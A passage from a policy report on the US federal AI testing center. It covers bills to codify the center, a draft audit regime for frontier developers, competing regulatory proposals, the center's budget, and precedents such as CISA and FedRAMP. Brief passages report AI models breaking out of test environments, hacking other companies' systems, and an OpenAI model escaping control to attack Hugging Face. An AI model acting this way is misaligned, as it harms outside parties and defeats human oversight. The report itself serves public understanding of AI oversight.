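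The defense bill for fiscal year 2027 was again the most likely vehicle for writing the center into law. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The bill was still pending in early November, when banks, utilities and other industries wanted to use it to renew a law on sharing information about cyber threats. The liability protections in that law were due to expire on 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The center's supporters had no comparable deadline, because the center would keep operating whether or not Congress acted.

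By custom, the leaders of the science and commerce committees would again have to agree to adding the center to the defense bill. Babin and Cantwell have each sponsored a 2026 bill, and Lofgren sponsored the 2024 House bill. Cruz is again the only one whose agreement is in doubt, and as chairman he can now also keep S. 3952 off his committee's agenda.

Both bills will expire in early January unless Congress passes them first. The House could still vote at the last minute, since it often passes uncontroversial bills quickly under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. But a single senator could then delay the bill. With no Senate markup and the funding unsettled in June, a statute looks unlikely before January.

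### What held them up

The dispute over preemption is the most plausible reason that House leaders didn't move quickly. Three weeks before the markup, Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft, the Great American AI Act, that combined codification with preemption (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Supporters of preemption had a reason to keep the two together, because the center is popular in both parties and preemption isn't. If the House passed H.R. 9363 alone, they could no longer offer Democrats codification in exchange for preemption.

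This explanation is an inference from the politicians' incentives, and Obernolte's behavior partly contradicts it. He introduced the center's bill separately two weeks after the draft and took it through committee. In July another part of the draft became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Obernolte co-led that bill too. He seems to have been willing to pass the pieces one at a time, so if anyone insisted on a package, it was probably someone else.

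Preemption explains the Senate's inaction less well, because S. 3952 contains no preemption provision and Cruz opposed its predecessor in 2024, before anyone had tied the center to a ban on state AI laws.

Some of the center's supporters no longer consider voluntary testing enough and want more than either bill offers, though they may still favor writing the center into law. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had organized the 2024 campaign to codify the institute, wrote to senators with other groups. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they cited incidents involving AI agents that summer and called for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" and compulsory independent audits. They also opposed giving up strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal ones. Steinhauser's group, which had endorsed S. 3952 in February, also signed.

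In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. H.R. 9363 and S. 3952 were not among the three.

Democrats will take control of Congress in January after the November election, which gives them another reason to hold out. Republicans were in the same position at the end of 2024. Democrats who want binding rules may see little point in spending their last weeks in the minority on a bill that excludes such rules.

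## Should the center test models or regulate developers?

To regulate AI developers, the center would need the power to demand information, write binding rules, issue licenses, impose fines or block a model's release. It has none of these powers now, and neither S. 3952 nor H.R. 9363 would give it any. Several proposals published since June 2026 would create such powers, but most would give the strongest ones to the commerce secretary or a new official. The main argument for keeping them from the center is that developers are more open with a tester that can't punish them, while the main argument against is that developers don't have to let such a tester in or act on its findings.

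Suppose a test shows that an unreleased model can help someone build a biological weapon, and the developer plans to release it anyway. Today the center could only tell the developer and other agencies what it had found. An office that could demand information would ask for the developer's own test results, and one that could write rules might have required certain safeguards in advance. Fines work mainly as a deterrent, because they come only after a violation. To keep the model off the market, the government would have to refuse a license or issue a blocking order.

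Congress can grant one of these powers without the others, as it did when it let NIST investigate building failures without regulating construction.

### The center in the Great American AI Act

The discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June would make the center a partial regulator. Section 102 of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the commerce secretary to establish the center within 60 days and appoint its director within another three months. The section does not place the center in NIST. Instead, the director would "collaborate" with NIST's laboratories, and with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies where appropriate. This would in effect take the center out of NIST, although the text would not prevent the secretary from putting it back.

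The director would have 27 duties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft incorporates text from S. 3952, which is why the list includes duties such as studying the computer chip supply. The director would also have to evaluate American and foreign AI systems. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that the center's main job would be research and testing to support policy.

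That description fits most of the list, but not the 24th duty. This duty makes the center responsible for licensing and disciplining independent verification organizations, the private auditors that would check whether AI developers are managing catastrophic risks. The center would write the rules for these auditors and could revoke their licenses.

After consulting the director, the commerce secretary would write separate rules under section 111, which covers what developers must publish and report. The attorney general and state attorneys general would seek fines in court. The center would therefore regulate the auditors directly and the developers mostly through those auditors.

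Trahan's office defends the use of private auditors in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) by saying that private organizations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the center can't just run the tests itself because adequate tests don't exist yet. Researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model, but they can't say when they have done enough to call it safe. Licensed auditors could try different methods, and the center could reject methods that stopped working.

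The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), questioned this choice in its comments on a similar blueprint. It counted roughly five frontier developers and suggested that government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of an auditing industry built from scratch. Auditing five developers twice a year would produce about ten full reports, which seems manageable for a well-funded public office.

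### How an audit would work

The audit rules apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Within a year of enactment, such a company would have to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable and material risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to cause the harm by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

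By the same deadline, the company would have to hire a licensed auditor, which would examine the company every six months. The company would have to give the auditor access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. It could set reasonable security conditions, but the auditor would have to report any that seriously limited the audit.

The auditor would check whether the company was following the law and its own framework, and judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The second judgment requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On a simple reading, a model with expected benefits of $20 billion would pass even if it had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is $10 billion. The benefits might go mostly to the company and its customers, while other people suffered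 the damage.

The auditor would send its report to the center, with any corrective actions it recommended. Within 30 days of the audit, the company would have to send the center its own report, summarizing the findings and stating what it had done or planned to do about them. This report would include the auditor's signed opinion on whether the company's response was adequate. Within another 14 days, the company would tell the auditor what actions it had taken, "if any".

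A new capability could appear between audits. If the auditor decided that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to warn the center, and the company would have seven more to respond.

### What if the developer ignores the findings?

If the auditor found that the company had broken its published framework, the company would be violating section 111, which requires developers to comply with their frameworks. An attorney general could ask a court for up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued, and for an injunction ordering the company to comply.

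If the auditor found instead that the framework itself was inadequate, the company could apparently decline to change it. Section 112 provides fines for failing to hire an auditor, denying it access, failing to file the report due after an audit, failing to keep records, or misleading the center. It provides no fine for rejecting a recommended fix or for failing to answer a warning that the auditor issues between audits, though an attorney general could seek an injunction to make the company answer such a warning.

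The draft provides for injunctions to ensure compliance with its provisions, none of which bars a company from releasing a model that has failed an audit. The Washington Examiner article therefore seems to overstate what the draft does when it says that an attorney general could ask a court to block deployment if an auditor found a product too dangerous to release.

The center could still order extra audits to see whether the company had made the recommended changes, refer violations for enforcement, and tell Congress what new powers it needed. The commerce secretary could also write rules on thresholds and methods for managing catastrophic risk, which might make an inadequate framework a violation. One clause requires the director to write provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". That might allow the center to order a developer to fix its safeguards,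 but the mention of licenses suggests that the clause is about auditors.

Lawsuits might influence a company more than the center could. The draft preserves claims under state common law, and a company that had ignored a written warning would be in a weak position if sued after a disaster. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the audit reports. Public embarrassment would be less of a threat, because the reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests and the center would publish only aggregate summaries.

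The draft makes auditors immune from claims over catastrophic harm caused by models they audited, except for deaths or serious injuries that result from their willful misconduct. Auditors would also depend on AI developers for their fees, so the center's control over their licenses would be the main check on leniency. The center would have to revoke a license if models the auditor had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards.

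### Problems in the draft

The timetable is tight. The secretary could take about five months to appoint a director, leaving seven months before the first audits were due. In that time the director would have to write licensing rules, take public comments on them and approve the first auditors. The draft doesn't say what a developer should do if no licensed auditor exists by the deadline. The section establishing the center and the sections on audits and transparency would expire three years after enactment, so audits would be compulsory for only two years even if they started on time.

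The draft also includes H.R. 9363's ban on using developers' information to regulate them. The ban covers whatever a developer gives the center for its listed duties, which include running the audit system. Read literally, the ban could prevent a developer's audit report from being used against it, even though another clause requires the center to refer such cases to the attorney general. A court would probably apply the ban only to information that developers volunteer, because audit reports are submitted under a different section. But a developer facing a large fine would have good reason to argue that the ban covers audit reports too.

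In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because of its sweeping preemption of state laws.

### The proposals that followed

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's oversight provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, with two cosponsors from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it first to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which had not handled the bill codifying the center.

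The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, moved some regulatory work away from the center. In the June draft, developers would have reported serious safety incidents to the center's director. Under the July bill, they would report to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. The commerce secretary could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a frontier developer's activities when there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office. The June draft did not include this power.

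In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws.

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill relies on private verification organizations and lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system.

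Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The bill also relies on private verifiers, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. It would therefore license models, whereas the June draft licensed only the auditors. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act would give the center the most power. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft soon after. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The government would set safety standards that models had to meet, and the commerce secretary could block a release.

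The center could also make companies set and keep to limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into developing them. It could require them to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. The secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months to start.

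The table runs roughly from the weakest proposal to the strongest.

| Proposal | Who would examine models | Strongest power over developers | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3952 | The center, using public or volunteered information | None | Nobody |
| H.R. 9363 | The center, with American developers' consent | None | Nobody |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Licensed private auditors; the center runs its own evaluations | Compulsory audits and reports, backed by fines | The center licenses auditors; attorneys general go to court |
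| FRONTIER Act, July | Private auditors | Emergency orders to suspend or restrict activities | Commerce secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private auditors | Blocking dangerous models | Federal government, with a new Commerce regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Private auditors | Approval required before release | New Commerce regulator |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards, limits on the pace of development, and blocking | The center sets the limits on pace; the commerce secretary blocks releases |

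Even Maria Cantwell, a sponsor of S. 3952, has moved toward regulation. In October she proposed new safety, testing and disclosure rules for frontier AI (Krishnan, 2026, *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI*).

At least one AI developer seems to prefer a milder law than the FRONTIER Act. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

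Congress has not settled the matter, but a White House group called the SI Force has already told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If they comply, private auditing will begin without a federal law defining which auditors count as independent or what developers must let them see.

### The case for a center that only tests

Developers have given the center material that a regulator might find hard to get, such as models with their safeguards removed. If a company expected a fine for each flaw, its lawyers would probably decide what to share, and they would tend to share only what the law required. The center would then learn less from informal conversations, in which a developer's engineers might mention a worrying result they don't yet understand.

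Compulsory access would partly make up for this. A law can require a company to hand over a model and its test results, and punish it for lying about them, but it can't easily make the company's staff volunteer their suspicions.

NIST's reputation for neutrality is another advantage. The agency gains little from finding a model safe or dangerous, whereas a regulator that had approved a model would have a reason to play down later evidence that the approval was a mistake. Customers and foreign governments might therefore trust measurements from a body that doesn't also decide which products may be sold.

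The tests are still immature, which is another reason not to give a tester power over releases. If nobody can say when a model has been tested enough, an official who must pass or fail it will be relying on weak evidence. The Washington Examiner article argues for private auditors on these grounds, but they are equally a reason to keep at least one public body free to develop better tests without having to defend past decisions.

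### The case for powers

When testing is voluntary, the center sees only what companies choose to show it. Its agreements have mostly covered models that companies intended to release, yet some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before any release. Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from her office, that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A test shortly before release would come too late to prevent such incidents. The June draft would require developers' frameworks to cover internal use as well, and the SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use begins.

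Schiff makes a similar argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He says that AI companies themselves are asking for regulation, and he calls putting "truly independent monitors" inside them a promising idea. He wants a law because a voluntary arrangement wouldn't cover every company. The developers that volunteer may well be the more careful ones, in which case the government would know least about the riskiest companies.

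The center also can't make anyone act on what it learns. The government can already use export controls to force a company to withdraw a model, as it did with Anthropic in June. The center apparently had little influence on that decision. A statute might therefore control this existing power more than create a new one, by stating what evidence officials need and how a company can contest their decision.

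But legal powers don't help much without enough people to use them. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote that the blueprint's proposed "gate" for frontier models "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The center would need the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

A deadline would make any shortage of staff more serious. If a company could release its model after 30 days unless officials objected, an office would in effect approve any model it couldn't finish testing in time. Without a deadline, the same office would delay every release until it caught up, and companies would press Congress to weaken the law. Private auditors would spare the center much of the testing, but it would still need people who could judge the quality of the audits.

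### What the UK institute achieved without powers

The UK institute is useful evidence because it has no power to fine an American developer or stop a release, yet American companies still give it access to their models. In the documents they released with their new models in mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the center with none.

Legal powers can't explain this difference, since both bodies depended on the companies' consent. The center's political troubles that year are a more likely explanation. The companies' documents may also omit some of the center's work, because companies decide which findings to mention and some of the work is classified.

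The UK institute's example shows that a capable tester can persuade companies to accept its help, but it is weaker evidence that one can persuade them to give something up. Fixing a vulnerability is usually cheap and protects the company's own customers. OpenAI, for example, could fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent without giving up the product. It would be much harder to persuade a company to withhold a model that the tester found too dangerous to release, especially if a competitor was about to release something similar.

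### Should one office do both jobs?

The attraction of the SAFE AI Act's approach is that an office that both tested models and regulated developers could act quickly on what it found, and its rules would reflect what its own staff had seen. It also wouldn't have to compete with a second government office for people who can evaluate frontier models, who are in short supply.

The case for keeping testing separate from regulation is stronger as long as developers volunteer much of what the tester knows. Separation would let the center keep admitting that its methods were uncertain, and let a company report a problem without reporting it directly to the official who might punish it. It would also give the government a second opinion if the regulator came under pressure to approve a model.

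Obernolte's two summer bills would have divided the work roughly this way. The center would have tested models under H.R. 9363, and a separate under secretary would have received incident reports under the FRONTIER Act. But H.R. 9363's limit on using developers' information would also bind the new under secretary, who might need an audit to obtain information the center already had.

An exception for imminent catastrophic risk would solve most of this problem. Developers could still discuss ordinary flaws in confidence, and they would know in advance which findings the center had to pass on. Congress could also give the center a legal right to examine frontier models while leaving fines and blocking orders to other officials. Developers would probably be somewhat less candid with a center that could demand access, but they could no longer withhold their most worrying models.

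## How is the center funded, and what would authorizing money change?

Most of the center's money comes from NIST's annual appropriation. In each fiscal year from 2024 through 2026, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the center. A federal technology fund added a one-time $10 million. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year, but the center would get no more than it does now unless Congress also appropriated more.

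### How the money reaches the center

Congress funds NIST through the yearly appropriations act for commerce, justice and science. The act divides NIST's money among three accounts, as the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) explains. The center's money comes from the largest, Scientific and Technical Research and Services, which also pays for NIST's laboratories. An explanatory statement published with the act sets out how the appropriations committees want NIST to divide that account.

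An office with no statute can be funded this way because the money is for NIST's work, which other laws already authorize.

The statement for fiscal 2026, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*, provides "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for work through the center. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could spend $4 million on the center and $51 million on AI work in its laboratories and still follow the statement.

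The 2026 act, reproduced by Bill Sponsor, gives the statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a statement from a House–Senate conference committee. Agencies normally follow the instructions in these statements closely because the committees that write them will also write the agencies' next budget.

### The budget from 2024 to 2027

A federal fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year. The amounts in this table are for the center unless otherwise noted.

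| Fiscal year | President's request | Committees in Congress | Enacted | Other money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None (the request came before the center existed) | Four senators asked for initial funding | Up to $10 million | $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund |
| 2025 | $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work, including the center | House Republicans planned to cut NIST by 6% | Up to $10 million | Possibly $4.3 million of the 2024 award |
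| 2026 | $831.9 million for all of NIST | For all of NIST: $1.28 billion (House subcommittee), $1.6 billion (Senate committee) | Up to $10 million | About $5 million of the 2024 award |
| 2027 | $27 million | House: up to $15 million; Senate markups stalled in July | No full-year act yet; stopgap at 2026 levels until 11 December | None reported |

NIST (2023) sent Congress its fiscal 2024 budget request eight months before Vice President Harris announced the institute. Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds later asked Senate appropriators for start-up money, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

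The AI Safety Institute's $10 million came out of NIST's existing research funding. Congress had just cut that funding from $890 million to $857 million, and NIST planned to "reprogram" up to $10 million of what was left, according to Szakal (2024), in *NIST Budget Update*. The institute was therefore competing with NIST's other research for funding. Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024) reported that NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told Congress the year's cuts had led to a hiring freeze and the loss of students and postdocs working on other standards. She also said it would be "very, very tough" to continue without more money for the institute.

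President Biden's fiscal 2025 budget, published by govinfo, proposed $65 million for AI across the Commerce Department. NIST said its share was $47.7 million in new money for AI research, standards and testing, but didn't say how much the institute would get. Congress instead extended the 2024 funding levels for another year, according to a coalition letter published by Public Knowledge (2025).

For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration proposed $831.9 million for all of NIST (NIST, 2025), which MeriTalk described as a $325 million cut. Appropriators in both chambers rejected the cut. A House subcommittee proposed $1.28 billion, and the Senate committee approved $1.6 billion, according to *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill* (Friedman, 2025).

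The final total was $1.85 billion, but $663 million of it was for projects that members of Congress had chosen. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that NIST's laboratory programs received slightly less than the year before. The center's funding limit stayed at $10 million.

### The 2027 request

The administration's fiscal 2027 request would more than double the center's budget while cutting NIST's total by more than half. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* adds $16 million to the center's existing base of $11 million, which is a little above the $10 million limit, for a total of $27 million. AI was the only part of NIST's research account to get a program increase.

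NIST's June budget slides give $28 million instead, apparently because they count an inflation adjustment of about $1 million for all of NIST's AI work as part of the center's increase. The better figure is $27 million, which both the budget submission and the House Science Committee's hearing document use.

The increase would pay for 34 new positions, including AI researchers and specialists in offensive hacking. Most of the senior technical salaries would be about $144,000 or $169,000. Pay and benefits would take only about $5 million of the $16 million in the first year, partly because NIST expected to need time to fill the jobs. Much of the rest would go to research contracts, outside services and equipment.

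NIST predicted that with the increase the center would publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 instead of four, and 12 instead of five by 2029. About $5 million was for research and publishing evaluations. Two months after the administration sent this request to Congress, administration officials told the center to pause its public reports. More money would not have prevented the pause, and appropriators could reasonably ask whether the center would be allowed to publish the reports they funded.

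The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026) would provide less, up to $15 million, and NIST would have to use part of it for grants on AI chip security and ways to verify where the chips are. The report doesn't set an amount for the grants, but if they cost more than $5 million, the center would have less than $10 million for everything else.

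Senate markups had stalled by July, and the House Appropriations Committee blamed Senate Democrats. Congress has since passed a stopgap law that funds the government through 11 December. At an annual rate of $10 million, the center would receive about $2 million for the 72 days from 1 October through that date.

*December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) describes another stopgap as the most likely next step. Rounds, who sits on the Senate Appropriations Committee, said his colleagues were discussing one that would last until February or March. Unless Congress makes an exception, the center could be halfway through the fiscal year before it receives any funding increase.

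### Does the center have $10 million or $15 million?

Two figures are in use for the center's fiscal 2026 funding. The lower one, about $10 million, counts only the annual appropriation. Transformer reaches about $15 million by adding half of the $10 million that came from the Technology Modernization Fund, because it describes that money as a loan spread over two years.

Congress created the fund in 2017 to help civilian agencies modernize their technology and added $1 billion in 2021, according to MeriTalk. An AI testing office is an unusual recipient. In *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), GSA justified the $10 million award by noting that agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them. The institute would be a shared resource for that work, and GSA predicted it would save the government billions of dollars.

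It's unclear whether the center has to pay the money back. Transformer called it a loan, GSA called it an investment, and Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, called it "a one-time grant" in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. If it was a loan, how much the center gains depends on the repayment terms. Stevens argued that the institute needed steady appropriations instead. She and Jay Obernolte had unsuccessfully asked for another $10 million through the regular budget.

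The timing is uncertain too. NIST's budget submission shows a $4.3 million transfer from GSA in fiscal 2025 "for IT modernization", which may be part of the award, but the submission doesn't mention the center. It shows no such transfer for 2026. However, NIST can carry some money over from one year to the next, and it planned to spend about $14 million more on AI in 2026 than Congress had appropriated for that year. The center could therefore plausibly spend $15 million in 2026, but $10 million is a safer estimate of what it can expect every year.

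### The comparison with the UK institute

The same difference explains why published comparisons with Britain disagree. The Associated Press story on ABC News puts the center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. Transformer says the UK institute has "almost six times" the center's funding. If that ratio uses Transformer's $15 million figure for the center, the British budget would be just under $90 million, fairly close to the amount implied by the AP story.

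Transformer also reports that the UK institute has more than three times the center's staff. The funding gap is even larger, so the UK institute probably has more to spend per employee on things such as computing and outside research. That may be one reason AI companies credited it with more discoveries than the center in mid-2026.

On these estimates, a center with $20 million would still have about a quarter of the UK institute's budget. With $27 million it would have about a third, and with $100 million slightly more than the UK institute.

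### Why $20 million, when Obernolte wants $100 million?

H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. At the June markup, Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that amount "insufficient" for all the responsibilities the center would have, Roll Call reported. His draft with Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

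The draft would also require the center to license private auditors, which would take more money. But Obernolte wanted $100 million for the center under H.R. 9363 as well, and that bill would give it less to do.

The $20 million figure seems to reflect a procedural limit more than an estimate of need. According to Transformer, a House rule keeps bills from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and the center's ceiling is $20 million. The committee has proposed $15 million for 2027.

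Accounts differ on what happened to Obernolte's $100 million amendment. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, says the rule blocked funding amendments before they were formally introduced. Roll Call, which covered the markup, and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* both say he offered his amendment and then withdrew it. I find their account more convincing because the amendment was discussed in public. Transformer's sources may have been describing other proposals, or they may have been right about the reason but wrong about the timing.

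The ceiling could well be why Obernolte withdrew the amendment. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, supported a higher figure but warned against authorizing the center in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill". A bill that exceeded the ceiling might have had trouble reaching the House floor. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment, so Obernolte probably didn't withdraw it for lack of votes.

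At a hearing on 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", but he didn't endorse $100 million. He said the government struggles to recruit experts who could earn more in industry, and he wanted the center to attract them for limited "tours of duty". His support for paying government testers was a change from a year earlier, when he wanted industry to run its own evaluations.

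Obernolte repeated at the hearing that the center would need "closer to $100 million a year". He cited news from that week that an OpenAI model had escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, which provides AI tools. The incident is a good argument for more testing, but it doesn't show how much testing $100 million would buy. The administration's $27 million request is the only one of these proposals with a detailed published breakdown.

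### If Congress authorizes $20 million and appropriates $10 million

If Congress passes H.R. 9363 and the next appropriations act again gives the center "up to $10 million", the center gets at most $10 million. Neither NIST nor the center can spend the other $10 million that the bill authorizes, or demand it from the Treasury. If NIST decides to spend only $8 million on the center, the center's director still has to carry out the duties in the new law.

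Section 22A authorized $93.7 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025, but the agency's budget shows only $51 million for AI that year. The AI budget then rose to $56 million in 2026, after the authorization had expired. The categories may not match exactly, but appropriators clearly didn't treat the authorized amount as mandatory.

An authorization can still help the center get money by giving supporters an official figure to cite when they ask appropriators for an increase. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators to raise funding for NIST and the center, without naming an amount. With a $20 million authorization, they could have asked why the center was getting half of what Congress had authorized. A multiyear authorization might also make it easier to plan long projects and recruit staff, though experienced applicants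 would know that the money still depended on a yearly vote.

Authorizing money would also give the center's funding some procedural protection. House rules generally let members object to appropriations that no law authorizes, or that exceed an authorized amount. The House often waives these rules, so the protection is modest.

The same rules could cause problems if the authorization is too low. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million, but the administration requested $27 million for 2027. Appropriators who wanted to provide the requested amount might need a waiver, and those who preferred a smaller budget could say that the center's own supporters had settled on $20 million. Obernolte therefore has good reason to keep looking for a higher figure before the bill reaches the floor.

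Appropriators could make the center's existing budget more secure without waiting for his bill. They could replace "up to $10 million" with "no less than $10 million", the kind of wording they already use for NIST's AI work as a whole. That would give the center a minimum budget for the year, which H.R. 9363 would not do.

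## What happened to other bodies that the executive branch created first?

Congress often lets a body created by the executive branch run for ten years or more before establishing it by statute, so the center's three years without one are not unusual. Of the six bodies compared here, Congress codified four. The other two, both technology teams, still had no statute when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. He turned one into a very different body on his first day, and his officials closed the other less than six weeks later. Even a statute did not protect the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which the administration dismantled in 2025 although Congress had not repealed the law establishing it.

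These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they are better evidence of what can happen to such a body than of how often it happens.

| Body | How it began | Its own statute | Time without one | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Homeland Security directorate, 2007 | November 2018 | 11 years | Still operating, with far fewer staff |
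| FedRAMP, the cloud-security program | White House budget office memorandum, 2011 | December 2022 | 11 years | Still operating; statute due to expire in December 2027 |
| National Counterterrorism Center | Executive order, August 2004 | December 2004 | 16 weeks | Grew, then faced cuts at its parent office |
| USAID | Executive order, November 1961 | October 1998 | Almost 37 years | Dismantled in 2025 |
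| US Digital Service | White House, 2014 | None | 10 years | Became the US DOGE Service in January 2025 |
| 18F | General Services Administration, March 2014 | None | 11 years | Closed in March 2025 |

### The cybersecurity agency

The Department of Homeland Security set up CISA's predecessor, the National Protection and Programs Directorate, in 2007. Congress had just moved much of the department's disaster-preparedness work to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and the department renamed and enlarged what was left. The department's letter to a House committee chairman, *Implementation of the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006* (2007), describes how it used a general reorganization power to add several offices. The commerce secretary used a similar power to create CAISI, but the directorate had more support in law because Congress had told the department to keep some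 of its offices and its Senate-confirmed head.

Under President Obama, the directorate had about 3,000 employees and field offices in 230 cities, according to the Department of Homeland Security. In October 2015, the department sent Congress a plan to reorganize the directorate and rename it Cyber and Infrastructure Protection. The department explained the plan further in *Cyber and Infrastructure Protection Transition Way Ahead* (2016). Defense Daily reported in *With Operations To The Fore, DHS Plans Reorganization Of NPPD* that members of a House panel wanted a say in the reorganization.

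Congress therefore had two reasons to legislate. The department wanted a clearer identity for the directorate, and the committees wanted some control over the result. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2017* (2017), a report on the bill, argued that the change would help with recruitment and give Congress "a vehicle for robust congressional oversight". The committee approved the bill by voice vote, and the Congressional Budget Office expected it to cost almost nothing. By then Trump was president, and Manfra (2018), a senior official in the directorate, told a Senate committee that his administration "strongly supports" establishing the agency.

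Even with this support, the bill did not become law until three years after the department sent Congress its plan. The House passed it in December 2017, the Senate passed an amended version in October 2018, and Trump signed it that November.

The *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018* gave the agency its name, a director, three divisions and a list of responsibilities. It gave the homeland security secretary no new regulatory or enforcement powers and authorized no additional money. The secretary can still move certain functions around inside the agency, but at least 60 days beforehand must certify that the move is necessary, brief the relevant committees and inform the public. This gives Congress time to object.

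### FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, assesses the security of cloud computing services that companies want to sell to federal agencies. It began in 2011 and is run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing.

By 2022 FedRAMP was popular but short of money, according to Washington Technology's *Defense policy bill features FedRAMP Authorization Act* (2022). ADI, a technology industry group, supported codification as "the first step to fully and robustly resourcing the program". CAISI's supporters make the same argument. A House-passed version of the FedRAMP bill credited the program with "steady and sustained improvements", so its sponsors were trying to strengthen something they thought already worked.

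In September 2022, Representative Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, brought a separate FedRAMP bill to the House floor under the fast procedure for bills with little opposition (Congressional Record, *FedRAMP Authorization Act*, 2022). It became law that December as part of the annual defense bill. Supporters of the AI Safety Institute tried the same approach two years later but failed.

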